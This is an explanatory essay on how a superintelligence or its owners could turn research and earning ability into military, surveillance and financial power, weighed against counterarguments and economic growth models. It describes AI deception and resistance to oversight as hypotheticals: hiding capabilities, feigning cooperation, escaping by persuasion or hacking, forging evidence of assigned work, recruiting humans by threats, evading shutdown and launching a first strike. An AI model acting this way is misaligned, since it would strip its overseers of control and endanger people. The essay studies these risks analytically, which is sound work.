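# How a superintelligence could turn technology research and economic productivity into military, surveillance and financial power

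## The two abilities and the kinds of power they could bring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* examines what such a system could do if it, or the people who ran it, wanted power. Two of the abilities he considers are technology research and economic productivity. A system far better than humanity at research could invent weapons and means of surveillance, and one far better at earning money could buy hardware, services and influence. Bostrom thought either route might lead to control over human institutions.

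Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard than superintelligence. The term refers to AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do, and some economic models add physical work. Much of the economic literature assumes only AGI, with a very large number of copies running, while Bostrom's argument concerns a system much more capable than its makers.

The idea of a machine that out-invents people goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had served as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called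 the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Despite this condition, he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with the later book, repeats the line about the last invention and lists what might quickly follow: molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology, self-replicating space probes and "weapons of all kinds". The reasoning is close to definitional, since a superintelligence is by definition something that does nearly everything better than people, including inventing. Whether anyone can build such a system and whether better inventing brings power are separate questions.

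### Six superpowers

Bostrom found ordinary measures of intelligence useless for his purpose, because even if someone established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. So he listed six strategically important tasks and described imagined systems by whether they excelled at each.

| Ability | Skills involved | Strategic use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | The system raises its own intelligence |
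| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | It reaches distant goals and overcomes intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | It recruits human helpers, talks its keepers into releasing it, sways states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | It takes over computers, escapes confinement, steals money, hijacks infrastructure and military robots |
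| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, and the paths to them | It creates a military force, a surveillance system, automated space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that earns money | It generates wealth, which buys influence, services and hardware |

Technology research and economic productivity stand out because both have legitimate uses. People build AI to do research and earn money, but nobody openly sells an AI designed to manipulate its owner. An AI could therefore become very good at either ability openly and with people's approval.

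According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, he counts an ability as a *superpower* only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that invents more than any living chemist still falls short if the world's chemists, with their laboratories and their own AI tools, together invent more than it does. Read literally, an economic productivity superpower means earning capacity greater than that of everyone else on Earth put together, and no company has come close to that. A system can also improve and still lose ground if its rivals improve faster. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft, continually works against the leader. The superpower threshold matters for Bostrom's largest conclusion, which concerns the whole world, but smaller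 leads could still bring smaller kinds of power.

Bostrom thought it conceivable that a system could have one of the two abilities and lack the other superpowers. A large collective of human-like digital minds might have the economic productivity superpower without the strategizing one. A specialised engineering AI might simulate molecules so well that it could design new computers or weapons to order, while having no skill at anything else. But he doubted the second example, because an engineer also has to interpret what the client wants, predict how the design behaves outside the simulation, deal with unforeseen faults and procure materials, all of which may take broad intelligence. This affects who ends up with the power, since a narrow inventing machine that couldn't plan would empower whoever gave it instructions, while a broadly intelligent one might have plans of its own.

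### Takeoff and decisive advantage

How far one system gets ahead depends partly on how quickly it improves. *Takeoff* is the transition from human-level machine intelligence to strongly superhuman intelligence. Bostrom distinguished fast takeoffs, which last hours, days or weeks, from slow ones, which last many years or decades, with moderate takeoffs in between. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one began. In a slow takeoff, several projects could be under way at once, with none overwhelmingly ahead. Bostrom also looked at six strategic technologies over which Cold War rivals competed, and estimated that the follower trailed the leader by between 1 and 60 months. Those gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

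He wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimisation power", roughly the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. At first nearly all of O comes from human engineers. Beyond a crossover point most of it comes from the system itself, so any gain in I increases O. If R stays constant and O equals I, growth is exponential. If R is instead inversely proportional to I, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's worked example, human effort alone had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months. He offered these figures only as an illustration and conceded that how R changes near the human level was not well understood.

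A project that got far enough ahead would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The project might not use that lead, but if it did so to suppress all competition, the result would be a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The term does not imply that such an order is good or bad, and a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

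Bostrom put these pieces together in a four-stage scenario for an AI that acts for itself. In the pre-criticality stage, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still depends on human programmers for most of the work. The recursive self-improvement stage begins when it becomes better at designing AI than they are. An intelligence explosion follows, and the system uses its skill at amplifying intelligence to acquire the other five superpowers. During covert preparation, it hides how capable it has become, pretends to be cooperative, gets onto the internet by persuasion or hacking, and makes money, legally or not, to pay for computing power, data and human services. In overt implementation, it no longer needs secrecy and may begin with a strike against anyone able to resist, using a weapon it has invented and secretly put in place. In Bostrom's diagram of the stages, only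 economic productivity is in brackets, presumably because a system that can steal has less need to earn. He warned readers against fixating on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human could think of.

### Who would hold the power

An AI in that scenario could seek power without enjoying it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explained this by *instrumental convergence*: some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim, since an AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips could both do more with extra computers, energy and money.

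A government could instead hold the power and use AI as its instrument. Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, suggests in its speculative post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking any international norm. Advanced AI could also help a small group seize a state. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarises an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how this could happen: developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader rather than to institutions, systems could have secret loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to superior abilities in strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development.

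Companies are the remaining candidate, and the concern about them is often less dramatic. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, described a tail risk in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, even if the AI is not malicious.

These holders start with different resources and legal powers. A government already has an army, police and the right to tax. A company has bank accounts and contracts that courts enforce, but a government can tax it, expropriate it or break it up under competition law. An AI acting for itself has none of this in its own name and must rely on people, theft or machines it controls.

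Bostrom thought an AI would also have an advantage because it would face weaker restraints than states and people do. States and people usually value each further gain less, so they refuse wild gambles. A state will not typically stake all its territory on a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI might. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can do it again. Anyone who can foresee being shut out in a later round has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI does not face this risk, and it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. A human leader with loyal AI systems in place of officers and officials would also escape some of this restraint, so the human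 and AI cases are less distinct than they look.

Still, evidence about what one holder of power can do does not automatically apply to another. A police force can track protesters with cameras, but it already has the cameras, legal authority and jail cells, which another holder may lack.

### Military, surveillance and financial power

*Military power* here means the capacity to destroy or disarm other people's forces, or to threaten this credibly enough that they give way. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to conquer the world, partly because conquest by nuclear war would have brought deaths and other losses on an almost unthinkable scale. Bostrom argues that enough technological superiority would remove that reason for restraint. His example is a nation so far ahead that it could safely disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with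 nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged.

*Surveillance power* is the capacity to observe people and their communications closely enough to find opposition and stop it early. For example, a ruler with a reliable lie detector could question every officer about plots once a month. Bostrom named lie detection among the technologies that might help a singleton to form, and thought that better surveillance might make one permanently stable. But he also thought that wider use of cryptography could make a strongly centralised singleton harder to establish.

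*Financial power* is the capacity to get things done by paying for them, or by owning what others need. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it made trillions of dollars, which its owners could then spend on research into still more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets rather than let a single actor become so dominant. Governments may act more slowly than this reply assumes, but money, unlike a weapon, does work only while other people honour it.

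A weapon design becomes military power only after someone has obtained materials and built, tested and deployed the weapon. Any of these steps may be a bottleneck, meaning that nobody can speed it up and it limits the whole process. Bostrom did not think these steps would hold a superintelligence back for long. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he wrote, and he judged that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get the physical work started. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

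### What could count as evidence

Nobody can observe a superintelligence at work, so all the evidence is indirect. Conceptual analysis can test whether greater intelligence implies greater power, which some critics deny. Economists can model how fast research and production would grow once machines did the work, and whether a leading country or company would pull away from its rivals, but the results depend on assumptions that the models cannot establish. Historical cases can show that a technical or commercial lead sometimes turns into rule over other people, and what else that required, but humans held the lead in all of them.

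Strategic studies can help assess whether any technical lead could overcome second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Field data on surveillance can show whether watching a population helps a government keep control of it. Tests of AI in scientific research measure how much of the inventing current systems can do and where they get stuck, and records of AI running businesses or trading do the same for earning money. The systems tested do not exceed the rest of civilisation combined at anything as broad as research or commerce. Their results can show the direction of progress and some of the obstacles to it, but getting from there to Bostrom's conclusion still requires argument.

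## The argument from greater intelligence to greater power

Bostrom's route from intelligence to control depends on several claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. Written out, the argument runs:

1. One AI system, or one group of copies, becomes far better than all its rivals at research or at earning money.
2. Thinking is the main limit on research and earning, so much better thinking brings many more inventions or much more income.
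3. Whoever controls the inventions and the income can convert them into force, information about opponents, or influence.
4. Rivals can neither match the lead nor stop its holder before the conversion is complete.

If all four premises are true, the holder gains power over its rivals, and in the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. For the argument to work, an AI acting for itself must also want power, or something that power would help it get, while a company or state must be able to keep its AI obedient. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, calls the version with an obedient AI the "dominance doctrine". It traces the doctrine's main disagreement with people who expect human extinction to the assumption that the AI can be controlled.

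The argument needs all four premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four together only a 24 per cent chance. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, complained in 2015 that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky often presented arguments about how bad the worst case would be as if they showed that it was likely. However, Sotala (2018) argued in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that focusing on one detailed story hides the alternatives. If any of several routes would lead to disaster, the total risk can be high even when each route is improbable.

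### One project against the whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, made the best-known objection to the first premise in 2014, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he doubted that there would be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being stronger than everyone. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, and he saw no reason why one small project would do it so much faster. Better software helps people write better software, but this gives the project little advantage if it helps outsiders nearly as much.

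Hanson's objection rests on his view of intelligence as ability averaged over many mental tasks, which a mind performs by combining a large number of detailed, specialised modules. A system that innovates well across a wide range probably needs thousands of good modules. To beat the whole world at innovation, a project would have to improve very many of them, which he thought was far too much work for a project of the size that produced nuclear weapons or rockets. He compared expecting this of one project to the mistake someone in the year 1000 might make on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, which would be to picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

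One commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that the modules may share a simple core, in which case a better core would improve all of them at once. Large language models have since given this reply some support, because a single network trained on a wide range of text improves at translation, programming and chemistry together. But they also partly support Hanson, because the leading models are expensive, and several companies build them by similar methods and sell access to outsiders.

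Hanson later restated his case in terms of past trends. In *AI Risk Again*, on Overcoming Bias, he expected AI to make the world economy double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he argued that single ventures and innovations have always been small relative to the world economy, and that large parts of the world grew together in the farming and industrial revolutions. To overtake everyone else, one venture would have to keep its key innovation from all the others throughout its growth. Its system would also need to manage an enormous internal organisation and have plans of its own. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) put the chance of the full scenario, including an AI that turns against its owners, at much less than one per cent.

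*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions what rule of inference entitles Hanson to project the trend. Someone judging whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction would work from the physics and economics of the explosion, and a table of past growth rates would be little help. This seems right, but a causal argument for local takeoff still has to explain how the small project gets ahead, which was Hanson's original question.

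K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that a single system would be needed. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future in which developers automate research piece by piece. Separate AI services would design chips, write code or run tests, each with a limited task and budget. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could, including improving AI, and none of them would need long-term goals.

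The usual reply is that the market will reward anyone who combines the services into agents, because customers want AI that can pursue a goal for a long time without supervision, which saves the most labour. Even if the services stay separate, Drexler's picture reduces the danger from AI itself much more than the danger from the people who control it. A company that owned the best services for weapons design, hacking and trading could use them all for its own purposes.

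### Large numbers of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he reasoned that training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run a great many copies of it.

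His figures adapt a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The owner could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the United States armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Even if each copy needed ten times as much computation, the owner could run about 30 million, which is more people than any company employs. Karnofsky compares this to a planet full of skilled humans who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet, and he thinks people would be right to worry about them.

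For this comparison, Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs work together against people, because he wants to know whether such an attack could succeed before asking why anyone would launch it. He relies on the same assumption to answer the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance one another. He says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. If the AIs instead stay loyal to their various owners, there is no single army of 300 million, and the owner with the most computers has the advantage.

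### Whether thinking is what holds people back

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) challenged the step from greater intelligence to greater power. Bostrom had observed that a fairly small change in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over nature. Davis pointed out that the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. He was also unimpressed by speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things by taking ten times as long.

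*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, by the AI risk research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers that the time saved is the reason to worry. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. A person sent back a thousand years with whatever modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably come to dominate the world they arrived in. MIRI also argues that comparing the brains of elephants and mice gives only weak evidence about AI, because the differences between them have little in common with the advantages of digital minds, such as extreme speed.

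Those figures cover only thinking. MIRI conceded in a note that if a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may limit progress more than the speed of thought does, and that people would then find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI. Suppose a project takes nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster cuts the nine years to less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year, so it is only ten times as fast.

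A superintelligence might also need fewer experiments, because it could choose them well or replace some with simulations. The reduction will vary by field. A mathematician needs hardly any equipment, but a weapons designer eventually has to test the weapon. Markets would also limit how much a superintelligence could earn. A share trader can gain only what other people stand to lose, and very large trades move prices against the trader. A manufacturer needs customers who can afford its products.

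There are also doubts about how much greater intelligence would advance research, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports two of them. The researcher Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that a technology's funding is strongly related to how fast it then progresses. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that intelligence might reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, in which case computers might match human intelligence and merely have quicker access to knowledge. Neither doubt is decisive, because funding is a poor measure of a change in who does the research, and there is no obvious reason for the limit to fall exactly at the human level. The skull limits the size of a human brain, and a data centre can be far larger.

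Participants in *Superintelligence 8* debated where human power came from. One argued that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people now but far less power, so perhaps human power came from storing knowledge and passing it on. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If culture is the main source of human power, a digital mind might do very well, since its copies could share everything that one of them learns. But it would start behind the accumulated knowledge of everyone else, which raises Hanson's question again.

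### How research and earning reinforce each other

Research and earning are more powerful together than either is alone. The owner of an invention can earn money by selling or using it, then spend that money on computers, laboratories and labour to produce more inventions. Karnofsky describes the same loop for copies of an AI, which earn money to rent or buy more hardware and also research how to run more copies on the hardware they already have.

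A simple model with invented figures shows how the two parts combine. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $50,000, and the copy earns $25,000 a year after its running costs. An owner who continuously spends all these earnings on more hardware doubles the number of copies about every 17 months. If the copies then find a way to halve the hardware each of them needs, the doubling time falls to about 8 months. In general, with N copies, net earnings e per copy and hardware cost h per copy:

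dN/dt = (e / h) × N

A superintelligence's skill at earning money keeps the income from each copy high, and its research lowers the cost of the hardware each copy runs on. But as the number of copies grows, they compete with each other for work, which reduces the income from each one. Their owner also tries to buy chips faster than factories can make them, which raises hardware costs. Doubling the number of copies is therefore easier early on than later.

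The loop can also expose inventions, because earning money from one usually means selling something that contains it, which customers and rivals can then study. As Hanson pointed out, an owner who keeps the invention secret avoids this but gives up the income. Trading on financial markets is a partial exception, because a trader can profit from a method without showing it to anyone. Governments have less of a problem because they can fund secret research with taxes.

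### Getting things built without a body

An AI runs on machines that somebody has to house, power and repair, and it cannot do physical work by itself. To get such work done, it can hire workers, place orders with contractors, trade with people or governments that have what it needs, or control robots. Some of this already requires no physical presence. Karnofsky notes that customers can rent servers without going in person, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency.

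An AI might recruit human allies with money, deception, threats or promises to treat them well once it was in charge. They could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so that the authorities saw only an ordinary business. Karnofsky calls such a site an "AI headquarters". Alternatively, the AI could stay on its developer's servers and forge evidence that it was doing its assigned work.

An AI could build a fleet of armed drones by ordering motors from one supplier, cameras from another and assembly from a third, without telling any of them what the finished product was for. The United States did something similar when it built the first atomic bomb, and most of the workers did not know what they were making. Soviet spies inside the project still found out, even though it had a government's backing.

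An AI with no legal standing would be much more vulnerable. Suppliers could refuse its orders, workers could reveal what it was doing, banks could freeze its accounts, and police could seize its warehouses. This may be why a participant in *Superintelligence 8* worried more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate than about one that traded shares. The shipping AI would already know how to get things done in the physical world.

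People could also turn the AI off. Davis proposed an off switch that the AI cannot reach, perhaps wired to a small grenade, and wanted conventional, well-understood software to run power grids and nuclear weapons. Karnofsky agrees that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for the AIs but takes little comfort from it. He expects companies to put AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and thinks a modest amount of property where AIs are safe from shutdown could house a huge population of them.

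As long as people run the mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed or disabled them would also destroy its own means of survival. People lose that protection once robots can do this work and repair one another. A human ruler who depends on soldiers and engineers is under a similar restraint, which would also disappear once robots could replace them.

### Capability and permission

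Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, generalise this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change its environment), and think that worries about superintelligence often conflate the two. Even as AI becomes more capable, people can limit its power through restricted access, audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through high-stakes work. Organisations would want reliable results on smaller tasks before trusting AI with larger ones, so a badly behaved system should fail early, while it has little power.

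The distinction is sound, but two things weaken the reassurance. First, other organisations need not move as slowly as the most cautious ones. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts, but the company soon had it running again and people kept using it. Second, a system that wanted power would have good reason to behave well in small matters, so good results there would not show what it would do later.

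People may also grant the permissions voluntarily. Sotala lists reasons why developers might let an AI act freely: profit or pressure from competitors, criminal aims, moral conviction, confidence that the system is safe, or desperation, for example in someone who is dying. An AI could also be in control in practice while remaining formally confined. If it only advised a company, but its advice had never been wrong, employees might not risk their jobs by going against it.

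### Whether rivals can respond in time

The fourth premise is about timing. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine defend it by arguing that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, a developer's progress depends on the AI it already has, so the gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. In their account, the leader then develops weapons or defences that its rivals cannot counter, such as large coordinated drone swarms, or cyberattacks that disable their ability to retaliate. Finally, it uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI programme.

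The claim that the leader's advantage will grow requires more than exponential growth. If two projects both double their capability every year and one is six months ahead, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The absolute gap widens, but a ratio of 1.4 seldom lets anyone disarm an opponent easily. For the ratio to rise, the leader's growth rate must exceed the follower's, which can happen if growth rates increase with capability. Theft, hiring and copying help the follower catch up. Still, a rapid takeoff may not be necessary, since the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that a single project could also get decisively ahead in a slow one.

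Rivals who cannot catch up can try to intervene by sabotaging data centres, cutting off the supply of chips, expropriating a company or going to war, provided they notice the danger and agree on what to do. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares them to those before a revolution, when people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

The threat of intervention might push an AI into acting early. Sotala considers two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so either may attack while its chances are still poor. A premature attempt is easier to defeat and might alert people to the danger, but it could also kill a great many people.

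### Catastrophe without conquest

This is why Sotala proposed a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is an edge in technology and other means big enough to create a catastrophic risk for society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. An AI could meet this threshold without ever having a decisive strategic advantage, for example if it destroyed a large part of humanity and perished in the process.

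A system could do major damage without being superintelligent. Sotala calls the capabilities sufficient for this *crucial capabilities*, and he concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How much skill a system needs depends on other people's defences. The same ability to design pathogens is more dangerous in a world that detects outbreaks late than in one that detects them early and develops vaccines quickly. Sometimes no unusual skill is needed, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

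If the threshold is the ability to kill ten million people, the argument is much easier to defend. The AI does not have to out-invent the rest of civilisation combined, and the argument can hold even if rivals could eventually stop it. The conclusion is also weaker, because an AI that could kill that many people might still be unable to govern the survivors. It could use this ability to coerce others only if it could also make a believable threat, survive the response and say what it wants in return. A state with a nuclear arsenal can do all of these things, but a fugitive AI might be able to do none of them.

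### Power handed over piece by piece

AI systems could gain power without seizing it if people hand it over. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a scenario in which companies, governments and individuals voluntarily turn tasks over to AI until they depend on it, and AI systems gradually come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but it is profitable and they like the results. Sotala also observes that the incentive to hand over more control grows as AI runs more of the economy.

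*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, voters and consumers gradually lose their influence, even if no AI plots against them. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The losses can also reinforce one another, since the owners of a highly automated economy could pay for political influence and use it to remove the remaining obstacles to automation.

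This route requires much less than a takeover does. AI only has to be cheaper or better than people at enough jobs, and people have to keep choosing it. No system has to outpace the whole economy, hide a plan or defeat an army. It isn't obvious who would hold the power afterwards. It might be a few owners of capital, the AI systems, or nobody in particular, with companies and governments all responding to competition that none of them controls.

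Hanson is less worried about delegation. Managers and officials already benefit themselves at the expense of the owners and citizens they are supposed to serve, and competition between organisations keeps these losses tolerable. He thinks people could bear losses two or four times as large if AI ran the organisations, because the economy would be growing so fast. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be only a small part of the world. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that competition would keep protecting people. Today, a company that treats its workers and customers badly loses out because they can leave. If machines do the work and other machines place most of the orders, their leaving may not hurt the company.

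## Economic models of automated research and production

Bostrom's argument assumes that thinking is the main limit on research and earning. Economists can explore this by taking a standard growth model, letting machines do the work people do now, and calculating how fast the economy would grow. Their results range from an improvement most people would never notice to physical output that eventually doubles every few weeks. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, which are easiest to see in the equation economists use to model research.

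### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995. In his model, the flow of new ideas depends on how much research effort people make and on the stock of ideas they already have:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−φ)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy, R is research effort and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

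(dA/dt) / A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

The exponent λ describes how discoveries increase with research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is lower, they make fewer than that because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how much harder ideas become to find as the stock of ideas grows. When φ is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

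For A to grow at a steady rate, the increase in R^λ must exactly offset the decrease in A^(−φ). This happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/φ is the return to research. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate of about 0.32 for the United States economy, from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make the economy only about 25 per cent more productive than it would otherwise be. The number of researchers also can't grow much faster than the population for long. Erdil and Besiroglu use this limit to explain why long-run growth has never been much above 3 per cent a year.

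### What changes when AI supplies the effort

An owner of AI can add researchers by running more copies, so research effort no longer depends on the birth rate. The simplest case is research on AI itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. A more efficient algorithm lets the owner run more copies, or cleverer ones, on the same machines. If research effort is proportional to A^s, the growth equation becomes

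(dA/dt) / A = constant × A^(λs − φ)

The growth rate now depends only on A, and it rises as A rises if

λs > φ, which is the same as s × (λ/φ) > 1

For the growth rate to rise, each improvement must add more than enough research power to offset the next one being harder to find. If it adds too little to offset this, growth slows even though no human is holding it back. If the two effects are exactly equal, growth is exponential.

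The pace of growth depends heavily on φ, as an example with invented numbers shows. If λ and s both equal 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and φ is 2, then the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months. If φ is 0.5 instead, they take 8.5 and 6 months, and later doublings come so close together that efficiency becomes infinite after about 41 months. Efficiency can't become infinite in reality, so some limit would have to change the exponents before then, but growth could still be extremely fast for a while.

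Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" only for the case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that the growth rate rises without any increase in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. They also point out that the explosion I. J. Good predicted would not follow if the difficulty of finding better designs rose fast enough.

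Acceleration becomes much easier once machines do the physical work too, because the economy can then use its output to build more of every input, including researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is capital, including the machines that have replaced workers. Doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2^β directly, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by a further 2^(λ/φ). If the two together more than double output, growth accelerates, so the condition is

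λ/φ + β > 1

Doubling the number of factories, machines and AI workers should roughly double output, which would make β equal to 1. Adding a return to research of 0.32 gives 1.32, and growth accelerates if the sum is above 1. A β of 0.69 would still be enough. Research alone would fall far short at the same return, although 0.32 describes the whole economy and the return for AI software may be different.

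### The slow part of a fast project

These equations treat research effort as a single quantity and leave out the waiting for experiments that came up earlier. Take a project of 100 weeks, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, it shrinks to less than a week, but the experiments still take 20:

speed-up = 1 / (0.8/100 + 0.2) ≈ 4.8

The whole project therefore runs about 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 5 times. After the speed-up, experiments take up 96 per cent of the project's time. More laboratories would help, but building them requires physical production, which is one reason the two abilities in Bostrom's argument are hard to separate.

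AI research depends on experiments that run on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting, or they might learn more from each run. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

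AI is also likely to help with some parts of AI research more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose the computation a system needs has two components, and AI can reduce only one. Progress is fast until that component is close to zero, then stalls because the other hasn't shrunk. A spurt can also end at a natural limit. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Spurts seem most likely where results are easy to check, as when researchers try to make existing models run faster. A new model design is harder to check because somebody has to train the model first.

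### Capital that reproduces itself

Today, a company that builds a second factory also has to find a second workforce. If robots could do all the work, the factory could produce its own workers along with its machines, and capital would grow like a population. Its growth rate is

g = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital) − yearly rate of wear

and the time it takes to double is

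doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

For example, if machines produced new machines worth 69 per cent of their own value each year, after replacing worn-out ones, their total value would double in a year.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how robot factories could build more and better robot factories, making production grow faster and faster. This industrial explosion would be the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and go more slowly at first, because physical tasks vary more than AI research does and companies have less data about how people perform them. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, whereas manufacturing millions of robots would take years.

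Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps using phone cameras and microphones to watch each task and give advice. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people who had lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. That seems optimistic to me for AI direction alone, because the best firms owe some of their advantage to things advice can't copy, such as location.

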